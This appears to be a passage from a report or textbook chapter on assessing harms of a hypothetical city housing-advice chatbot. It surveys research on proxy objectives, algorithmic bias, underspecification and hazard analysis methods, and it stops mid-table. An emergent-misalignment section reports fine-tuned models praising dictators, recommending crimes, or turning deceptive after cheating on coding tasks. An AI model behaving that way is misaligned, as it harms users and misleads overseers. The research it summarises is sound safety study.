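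Unfortunately, the designer now has to know when well-being, which was too hard to measure, has become the attribute that matters most. The city's problem is easier because, although it can't check every answer for accuracy, an officer could check 200 a month. If accuracy fell while ratings rose, the provider could add a penalty for wrong dates before training the system further.

The model leaves out several things that would change its conclusions. Once its constraint binds, every improvement uses up a limited resource, whereas in practice connecting the assistant to an up-to-date list of deadlines could make its answers both more accurate and more popular. Training in the model continues until the proxy can go no higher, but a provider can stop after a week, and the theorems don't establish how soon the losses begin. The model also has only one utility function, although tenants, advisers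 and the city treasurer want different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. The model gives an assessor good reason to look for trade-offs, but the assessor still has to establish which ones exist.

### The unethical optimisation principle

An optimiser can also go wrong when it chooses among ready-made options. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) considers an AI that sets insurance prices. Some price differences are legitimate, but exploiting customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around can also be profitable. The paper counts a strategy as unethical if stakeholders who understood that the company had used it might impose a penalty, such as a fine or boycott. The AI chooses the strategy with the highest apparent return, which does not include the cost of that penalty.

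If ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable on average after penalties, the unethical ones must look more profitable on average before penalties. Where the penalties vary between strategies, the apparent returns of unethical strategies are also more spread out. A system that picks the strategy with the highest apparent return then favours unethical strategies even more, because the wider spread puts more of them among the highest returns.

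Let η be the proportion of available strategies that are unethical and *p* the probability that the AI chooses one. The *unethical odds ratio* compares the odds under optimisation with the odds under random choice:

Υ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

Suppose 5% of strategies are unethical and the ratio is 10. A random choice has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, of being unethical. Optimisation raises these to about 0.53, which gives a probability of

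0.53 / (1 + 0.53) ≈ 0.35.

An AI choosing from a set of strategies that is 95% ethical has about a 35% chance of picking an unethical one. If only 1% of the strategies were unethical, the chance would still be 9%.

The size of the ratio depends on how common extreme returns are. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, very high returns are rare but not vanishingly so. In the example that Beale and colleagues use, the chance of a return above *x* is *x*^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. If unethical returns are spread out more by a factor of 1 + γ, their chance of exceeding a high *x* becomes

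(*x* / (1 + γ))^(−ν) = (1 + γ)^ν × *x*^(−ν).

Unethical strategies are therefore over-represented among the highest returns, with an odds ratio that approaches (1 + γ)^ν as the number of strategies grows. With ν = 7, an extra spread γ of 5% gives a ratio of about 1.4, and 50% gives about 17.

In a *thin-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), the ratio has no upper limit. If unethical strategies return half a standard deviation more on average, they are about 3 times as likely as ethical ones to return more than 2 standard deviations above the ethical average, and about 7 times as likely to return more than 4. As the number of strategies available to the AI grows, the highest return tends to rise, and the probability that the AI chooses an unethical strategy approaches 1.

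It approaches this limit slowly, though. Beale and colleagues simulated choices among 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. With normally distributed returns, the choice was unethical 41% of the time when the unethical strategies' average return was half a standard deviation higher, 54% when their returns were 20% more spread out, and 87% when both were true. With a somewhat fatter tail, the three figures were 20%, 34% and 50%.

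These results assume that the returns of different strategies are independent. Real strategies often resemble one another, so a million slight variations may amount to only a few hundred independent options. Beale and colleagues suggest estimating that smaller number from the data. The results also assume that unethical strategies have the advantage, but if residents reward accurate advice, optimising for ratings could favour honest answers. The definition covers only conduct that somebody might punish, so it misses harm to people who never find out or have no power to object.

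For a language model, it's unclear what a 5% share of unethical strategies would mean, because nobody has a list of the possible answers to count. Training also adjusts the model gradually rather than picking the single best answer from a fixed set. The formula therefore can't give the city a probability, but it does support Beale and colleagues' recommendation to rank a sample by apparent return and inspect the top. The officer who checks 200 answers a month should include many of the highest-rated ones, since training makes answers like these more common.

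### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

A proxy can do harm even if a system only predicts it, and does so accurately. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs over the next year, and its designers had excluded race from the data.

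The study used the algorithm's scores, later costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically entered the programme's enrolment process. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, would have raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

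The algorithm forecast costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Possible reasons, based on earlier evidence, include barriers to care, lower trust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. An assessor who tested only how well the algorithm forecast costs would have passed it.

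To test how much the choice of objective mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on different targets. The top group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions involved a trade-off, because the top group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1% while its share of active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%.

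Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors saw information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

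When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. An experimental target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure measures how well the scores matched illness, not whether patients would have become healthier.

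By 2021, Obermeyer and colleagues had worked with dozens of organisations and found that aiming at the wrong target was far more common than aiming at the right one and missing it for some groups. They advise retraining an algorithm on a target closer to the ideal, or suspending it if that is impossible. They also warn that no automated check can detect a wrong target, because someone first has to say what the right one would be.

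### Engagement on Twitter

Hospitals could switch targets because their records already contained a better one. Social networks have plenty of data on what users click but much less on what they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference between what users engage with and what they value on Twitter (now X), whose main timeline ranked posts by predicted *engagement*, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger for two minutes.

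In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The recent tweets served as the baseline, so the comparison accounted for each person's choice of accounts to follow. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

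The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. Tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the baseline (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17 SD). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than the baseline's (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so judging its political tweets by time spent gives a different result from judging them by users' stated preferences.

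One remedy is to rank by what users say they want. The researchers simulated this by choosing, for each person, the ten highest-rated tweets out of about twenty collected. Anger and partisanship fell. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new objective also left out exposure to views that people don't ask to hear, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views.

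This is good evidence about what the algorithm selected over two weeks, but weaker evidence of lasting harm to attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other party, although such experiments can't detect whether ranking changes what people choose to post. Their own participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the alternative ranking was limited to a pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement.

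If the city replaced thumbs-up with a better survey question, the assessors would have to go through the table again to find what the new objective leaves out.

### Underspecification

Even if the city found an objective that left out nothing important, the assistant could still fail, because many different systems can score equally well on the same objective. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on *held-out data*, which are examples like those in training that developers set aside for testing. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, determine which of these models the process produces.

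Epidemics that will peak at different sizes can look the same in early data. In a simple model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 and one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 both grow at 0.1 a day, so they fit the early data equally well, and more data from the same weeks would not help to choose between them. Yet in the standard version of the model, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second.

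Large learned systems have the same problem. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values were all right about 76% of the time on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on pixelated ones.

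Medical systems showed similar differences. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease performed alike on photographs from the types of camera used in training but varied more on a type that was not. Ten versions of a skin-condition model differed in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory. Versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging whether sentences have similar meanings, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

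These models are old and small by current standards, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones. Two versions of the city assistant could earn identical ratings in March even if one looks up each deadline in the city's current rules and the other has memorised the deadlines. Their answers would differ only when the rules changed in April. An assessment therefore applies only to the model that the assessors examined, and the provider can't assume that it holds for a retrained model just because the objective and data are the same. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a specific requirement under conditions that ordinary test data don't cover. For the city assistant, assessors could change a deadline in the rules and check whether its answer changes too.

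### Emergent misalignment

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to 8 questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

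Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct advice did not. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Advice with subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than advice with obvious ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers also caused misalignment.

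One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and training on bad advice strengthens their imitation of the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" was stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found related patterns in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

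The effect does not always occur, and it can be reversed. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, mixtures of correct and incorrect advice caused broad misalignment only when enough of the advice was incorrect, and about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most related to the harmful patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did.

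Even the contrast with the security course does not always hold. In Nadaf's experiments, the smaller model gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Researchers can't yet predict from a data set alone whether a particular model will change.

The city assistant's further training meets some of these conditions, since it uses questions and answers, and confident mistakes can earn a thumbs-up. But users don't give a thumbs-up because an answer is wrong, and most popular answers may well be correct. This is another reason to measure the share of mistakes among the highest-rated answers. The provider should also put the same questions to the assistant before and after each round of training, including some about subjects other than housing and benefits.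 The choice of questions matters because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, so a model could answer one set of questions normally and still give harmful answers to another.

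## Tracing how the system could cause harm

A list of omitted attributes shows what the city assistant could damage, such as a tenant's benefit or an adviser's time, but not how the damage would happen. The provider can't fix "bad advice" until someone works that out. The next task is to use a description of the system to list hazards, each specific enough for the provider or the city to remove.

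### Direct and indirect effects

Assessors can begin by listing the people the assistant affects. Residents who use it are easy to list, but it also affects people who never do. A tenant's children have to move if bad advice leads to an eviction. Housing advisers spend time correcting the assistant's mistakes. Applicants with good claims wait longer if it encourages thousands of hopeless ones. Residents who can't read its answers lose their only source of help if the city closes the telephone line.

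Older lists of software risks seldom cover harm to the people a system affects. Tan and colleagues describe one list of twelve risks, only one of which concerns effects on users, society or the environment. Another list has sixty-four risks, two of which concern users. Nearly all the rest are threats to the software project or the organisation behind it.

For each group of people, assessors can ask how serious a mistake would be, whether the group is especially vulnerable, and whether its members can avoid the system. The assistant poses less risk to residents who can still phone an adviser.

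Tan and colleagues then separate two kinds of risk. *First-order risks* come directly from choices made in conceiving, designing and building a system. *Second-order risks* are the effects that follow when the system interacts with the world. If the assistant has memorised last year's deadlines, that is a first-order risk, and the tenant's lost benefit is a second-order one. That loss can have further effects, such as the tenant falling behind on rent. The harms that matter most to residents are usually indirect, because "direct" here means close to the design.

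A system can carry first-order risks even when it works perfectly. Some come from its intended use, since advice about evictions is more dangerous than advice about library hours. Others come from misuse, such as when a housing officer pastes the assistant's answer into a formal decision. The assessors would ask whether the city can prevent, notice and stop such misuse.

The separation also saves work, because a team can drop an indirect effect if the system lacks the weakness that would cause it. For example, an assistant that stores no conversations can't leak an archive of them. But the team has to know every way the effect could happen before dropping it, since a conversation left open on a library computer could expose the same private details.

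### Seven sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses an invented example to show why the origin of a problem matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. Her colleague's model for hiring laboratory technicians favours men, so he adds more applications from women. This changes nothing, because his model learned from human ratings of the applicants and the new applications came with the same kind of ratings.

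Suresh and Guttag describe seven sources of harm, which they call biases. The last column applies them to the city assistant.

| Stage | Source | What goes wrong | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | The assistant copies the suspicious tone of old letters to single parents |
| Data collection | Representation bias | The data contain too little about some people | Few training conversations come from recent migrants |
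| Data collection | Measurement bias | A proxy is poor, or works differently for different groups | Some groups give a thumbs-up out of politeness |
| Development | Aggregation bias | One model treats unlike cases alike | "Notice" means different things to private and council tenants |
| Development | Learning bias | A training choice widens gaps in performance | Shrinking the model to save money makes it worse on rare benefits |
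| Development | Evaluation bias | The test data don't resemble the users | Officials write all the test questions in formal English |
| Deployment | Deployment bias | People use the system differently from how its designers intended | Staff treat its answers as official decisions |

Evaluation bias is easy to miss because it hides the other problems. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common collection for testing facial analysis and 4.4% in another. A system that failed on half of the images of dark-skinned women in the second collection would lose 2.2 percentage points of overall accuracy.

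The table is most useful for checking a list of hazards the team has already made. If no hazard on the list fits a row, the team should be able to explain why. The categories overlap, and Suresh and Guttag give no matching checklist of remedies, to avoid implying that a complete set exists. Most of the rows concern the model and its data, so they would not prompt the team to ask what happens when a tenant takes the assistant's advice to court. Safety engineers have methods for tracing those later consequences.

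### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) dates from the 1940s, and engineers have used it on military equipment and spacecraft. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, give these steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. List the ways in which each one could fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
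4. Identify the cause and rate how often the failure is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify how anyone would notice, and rate detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means least likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

A team can find failure modes by asking what happens if a function fails completely, works only partly, goes too far or has an unintended result. If the function is "tell residents their deadline", the assistant might leave out the deadline, give the date without the time, warn people who have no deadline, or make up a deadline.

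Multiplying the ratings is convenient but can mislead. Suppose the city's team rates two failures as follows:

| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a tenant facing eviction that no deadline applies | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Links to last year's application form | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 |

The outdated form comes first. Multiplying the scores treats losing a home, scored 10, as about three times as bad as filling in a form twice, scored 3. The assessors never made that judgement. They chose 10 because nothing on their scale was worse, and a ranking doesn't measure how much worse one item is than another.

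A small change in one rating can also reorder the list. If one assessor raises the frequency of the eviction mistake from 2 to 3, its product becomes 120 and it moves to the top. Before release, the frequency rating may be little more than a guess. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), a research scientist said it was impossible to say whether some concerns were 10% or 90% likely.

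The detection rating can improve without making everyone safer. If the city starts reading a sample of conversations every Friday, the team might lower the rating for the eviction mistake from 4 to 2, which halves the product to 40, but a tenant whose hearing is on Wednesday is no safer. The team must also check whether a high rating means that a failure is hard or easy to detect. The 2022 paper reverses the scale, giving 10 to the failures most likely to be detected, which would rank hidden failures lower.

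A safer practice is to keep the three ratings separate and examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. This still misses harm that occurs when no part has failed. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft whose software wrongly registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

### System-theoretic process analysis

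*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, works in the opposite direction from FMEA. Analysts start with what people could lose and work back to the decisions that could cause those losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method for machine learning and recommends listing four to six losses, then two to six hazards.

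In the city's case, the losses might be a tenant's home, a resident's benefit, private information and the advisers' time. One hazard that could lead to the loss of a home is that a tenant with a court date believes no deadline applies. The analysts also draw a boundary around what the city and provider can change. It includes the assistant's answers, its training and the city's advice line, but not the court's calendar.

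Next, the analysts draw who controls what. A *control action* constrains what someone or something does, and *feedback* is the information that comes back. A first version for the assistant could look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Provider | Sets permitted topics and supplies current rules | Monthly figures on use and ratings |
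| Provider | Assistant | Trains and instructs it | Residents' ratings |
| Assistant | Tenant's next step | States what to do and by when | The tenant's next message |
| Tenant | Court case | Replies to the court and attends the hearing | Letters from the court |

The third row is debatable because a tenant can ignore the assistant's advice. Rismani and her co-authors faced the same question about a system that warns doctors of infections in premature babies. Doctors who may disregard an alert control how they use it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert in effect controls them. A tenant with nobody else to ask is closer to a doctor who must act on the alert, so the city should treat the assistant as a controller.

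The table also reveals a gap. No information about the court case reaches the provider or the city.

The analysts then go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a car's computer commanding a shift into "park" while the car is moving. The command is harmless in a stationary car, so a description of an unsafe action has to include the circumstances. For the advice about deadlines, the four possibilities are:

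- **Withheld.** A tenant describes court papers, and the assistant doesn't mention a deadline.
- **Given.** The assistant states that no deadline applies when the court has set a hearing.
- **Mistimed.** The assistant asks ten questions about income before mentioning the hearing, and the tenant has already left.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long.** This applies only to actions that last. If the assistant sent reminders, it might stop sending them after the court postponed the hearing.

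Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. One such action is falsely telling a tenant that no deadline applies. A tenant writes that a letter about eviction has arrived and asks whether to do anything yet. The letter comes from the court and contains a hearing date, but the tenant doesn't mention this. The assistant assumes the letter is an early warning from the landlord and answers that no deadline applies. The tenant gives the answer a thumbs-up and does nothing about the letter. Three weeks later, the court hears the case in the tenant's absence and orders the eviction. The provider never finds out, and its next round of training on user ratings makes similar answers more common.

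Everything except the answer worked as designed. Correcting this answer would help the next tenant who asks the same question, but the provider would still reward reassuring mistakes about other deadlines.

To turn the analysis into requirements, the team can begin by reversing the hazard, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI. Here that gives "no tenant with a court date may believe that no deadline applies", which nobody can guarantee. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, uses a narrower form, in which a named controller shall or shall not take an action under stated conditions. The city could write two such requirements:

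- When a user mentions eviction or court papers, the assistant shall not say that no deadline applies. It shall ask the user to look for a date on the papers and offer a call with a housing adviser that day.
- The provider shall not train the assistant on ratings of answers about legal deadlines unless an adviser has confirmed that the answers are correct.

A tester can check whether the assistant meets the first requirement by asking it several hundred differently worded questions about eviction and counting the violations. The second requirement stops the training from reinforcing the mistake. Both requirements have drawbacks. For example, if 2% of the month's 100,000 conversations mention eviction and half of those users accept a call, the advisers have 1,000 extra calls to make. If they have staff for only 300, a tenant whose hearing is tomorrow could wait behind people with weeks to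 spare. This is a new hazard, so the team would have to repeat the steps and perhaps require advisers to call the most urgent cases first.

### Trials on machine learning systems

Most of the detailed evidence on using these methods for machine learning comes from Rismani and her co-authors. For the 2022 paper, they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, then discussed each for about ten. Participants liked how structured the methods were, and several valued STPA for starting with the people a system might harm. But they doubted that their employers would give them time to use the methods, and they found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions. These were first impressions from people with no expertise in either method, so they show that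 the methods appeal to practitioners but not whether the methods work.

The 2023 study put both methods to use. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who built or evaluated systems that generate images from text. They then analysed three stages of such a product:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
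| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, and none required detailed knowledge of the model. In the first stage, 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. One was that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words from particular social groups, leaving artists from those groups with a product that didn't recognize their language. STPA also uncovered problems between people, such as the ethics team sending its requirements to the product team too late.

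The counts show that both methods produce plausible hazards with modest effort, but there was no comparison group to show how many the team would have found by simply talking for 12 hours. The same person also led every analysis, so the two columns are not independent. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published work, but they acknowledge that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate.

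The 2024 study used nine control diagrams to apply STPA to three systems: the infection warning, an automatic insulin pump and image generation for film storyboards. It found that an audit of the infection model alone could find its accuracy acceptable even if doctors trusted its alerts too much or misread them. It also identified a scenario that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards. The city would face this if an update let tenants upload photographs of court letters while advisers still followed procedures written on the assumption that nobody used the assistant for court cases.

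More recent work has moved towards advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published argument for the safety of an AI system and identifies causes that unstructured analysis may miss. One hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards fall behind the abilities of the model in use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a report going out with unresolved errors and someone tampering with the system description to steer the results.

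These applications extend STPA to new systems, but a fair test of its value would compare it with another approach. Researchers could give similar teams the same description of a system and the same number of hours, and have half use STPA and half hold an ordinary discussion. They could then check which teams had listed more of the problems that appeared during the system's first year.

### Consultation with affected people

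The quality of any such list depends on who writes it. An AI ethicist in the 2022 interviews admitted that the team had blind spots and looked at other countries from an American perspective. People who live with a problem often know things that assessors don't. Suresh and Guttag describe a project that hired people from the community to interpret tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The people hired recognised that some phrases that might sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

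Tenants could give the city similar help. They might explain that many of them call every letter about rent "the notice", so the assistant may not recognise a question about eviction. They might also explain that a family shares one phone and someone else may read the conversation, which affects what the assistant can safely display.

Affected people may also disagree with a system's owners about which mistakes matter most. In Suresh and Guttag's example of software that predicts crime, police may care most about missing a dangerous person, while residents may care most about wrongly marking someone as dangerous. These disagreements have a large effect in STPA because every later step depends on the losses chosen at the start. In the 2023 study, the list of losses included creativity and access to artistic tools because of the artists' concerns, whereas the developers emphasised efficiency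 and image quality.

Consultation takes time and money. A product manager in the 2022 interviews pointed out that the right people usually aren't on the team, so someone has to find them, explain the project and help them contribute. The explanation is essential because a tenant who doesn't know that ratings train the assistant can't object to that. Two 90-minute sessions with 12 tenants would also take 36 hours of the tenants' time, which the city should pay for, and some tenants would need interpreters or childcare.

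Even where the law requires consultation, it becomes a formality when nothing can change as a result. This is likely if the city has already signed the contract and announced the launch date, or if it invites only satisfied users and asks whether they like the assistant. To guard against this, the city can write down beforehand which decisions are still open, then publish participants' objections, what it changed in response, and why it rejected the rest. If several rounds of objections have changed nothing, the city is probably consulting too late or asking the wrong questions.

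### Hazards missing from the list

STPA can look more complete than it is, because it covers only what the analysts put in their diagram. With five control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe, they can show that they examined all 20 possibilities. But if they did not draw landlords as users, the procedure would not prompt them to ask whether a landlord could use the assistant to write threatening letters. Thomas (2025) describes a more formal way of building scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps, but reviewers also have to notice what is missing from the diagram. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that their version of STPA "cannot compel an analyst to be exhaustive", but argue that a written list of losses at least makes omissions visible, so that others can challenge them.

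They also suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work separately and compare their lists. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common, making 25 different hazards. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's hazards. If the second analyst also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total, including about 5 that neither found.

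This estimate, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, neither of which is likely. Both teams will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If nobody on either team has faced eviction, both teams may miss the same hazards, and their close agreement will look like evidence that the list is nearly complete. Records of past incidents can supply some of the missing hazards, but a hazard that nobody has encountered or imagined will not appear on any list or in the estimate.

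## Using past incidents and language models to suggest harms

A hazard missing from a team's diagram may already have hurt people elsewhere. Assessors can search public incident records for such cases and ask a language model to propose harms that no record contains. Both methods produce more suggestions than a team can use, so assessors still have to choose among them.

### Failures of imagination

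In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that people misjudge the future either through a failure of nerve, when they can't believe that something new will be possible, or through a *failure of imagination*, when they picture the future too simply to see what will follow. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) argues that failure of imagination is now the greater danger in AI, since few developers doubt that AI can be applied to almost anything.

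Researchers read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun asking authors to describe the possible harms of their research. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments. Some mentioned harm only in connection with war or mass disaster, or assumed that users might have bad intentions but developers would not. Better statements came from authors who named several affected groups, admitted uncertainty and considered whether the proposed safeguards could also cause harm.

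Boyarskaya and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was. Poor imagination is one possible explanation for the patterns. Another is that authors think of harms but leave them out to make their papers look good. Suggesting more harms helps only authors who hadn't thought of them.

Without help, people tend to think of the same few harms. Checklists are a common remedy, but a general checklist can't cover the differences between systems and the people they affect, and it may narrow what its users think about. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, 79.1% of the answers from participants who had read no stories concerned privacy and well-being. Participants who first read generated stories about users spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. An even spread isn't necessarily more accurate, because a healthcare system may threaten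 privacy more than anything else.

The city's team would probably think of wrong deadlines and leaked conversations. It might not think of a resident who gets a pay rise, asks the assistant about something else, and isn't told that residents must report changes in income. The city then overpays the resident for eight months and demands the money back.

### Collections of past incidents

Three public collections are useful starting points, and they include different things. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses. AIAAIC also includes controversies, so a dispute over a planned system could appear there before the system has hurt anyone. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news reports for incidents and hazards.

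A harm usually reaches these collections only if someone notices it and makes it public, which favours sudden events with an obvious victim and a well-known product. A chatbot that insults a customer is more newsworthy than one that wastes ten minutes of every resident's time. Patients could hardly have reported the bias in the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because it became visible only when researchers compared thousands of records.

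The number of entries also depends on how people collect them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) took 346 incidents from AIAAIC for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months, an increase from about 19 a month to 84. Over the same periods, the number of AI products it collected from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, fell from 9,688 to 755. Companies are very unlikely to have cut their launches that much, so the fall probably reflects how the products were collected, and the rise in incidents may partly reflect collection too. Incident collections also don't record how many people used each system without trouble, so the city can't use them to estimate how often an assistant like its own will cause harm.

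Past incidents can show how harm comes about. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that unreliable models accounted for more than half of the cases in the AI Incident Database. Irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance accounted for 30.9%, and 15.1% involved both kinds of failure. A team that reads only about model errors would therefore miss many of the ways people misuse a system or trust it too much.

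### How RiskLens selects incidents

RiskLens is a program that recommends a few of 2,034 past incidents, five by default, for a particular product. Reading them all would take about 100 hours at three minutes each. Tang and colleagues built the program from those incidents and 10,443 product descriptions. GPT-4o assigned each description one value from a fixed list for each of eight features, such as "healthcare" for the application domain.

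For each incident, the program then calculates

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × *t* + *b*).

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature and 0 if they don't. Each β is the weight of that feature, *t* measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents.

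The table applies the published weights to the city assistant and two invented incidents. In the first incident, an airline's chatbot makes up a refund rule. In the second, officials in another city use a faulty calculator, built from ordinary programmed rules, and wrongly stop families' benefits.

| Feature | Weight | Airline chatbot | Benefits calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Match | |
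| Application domain | 1.058 | | Match |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | | Match |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | Match | |
| Output type | 0.762 | Match | |
| Target user group | 0.650 | Match | |
| Model class | 0.632 | Match | |
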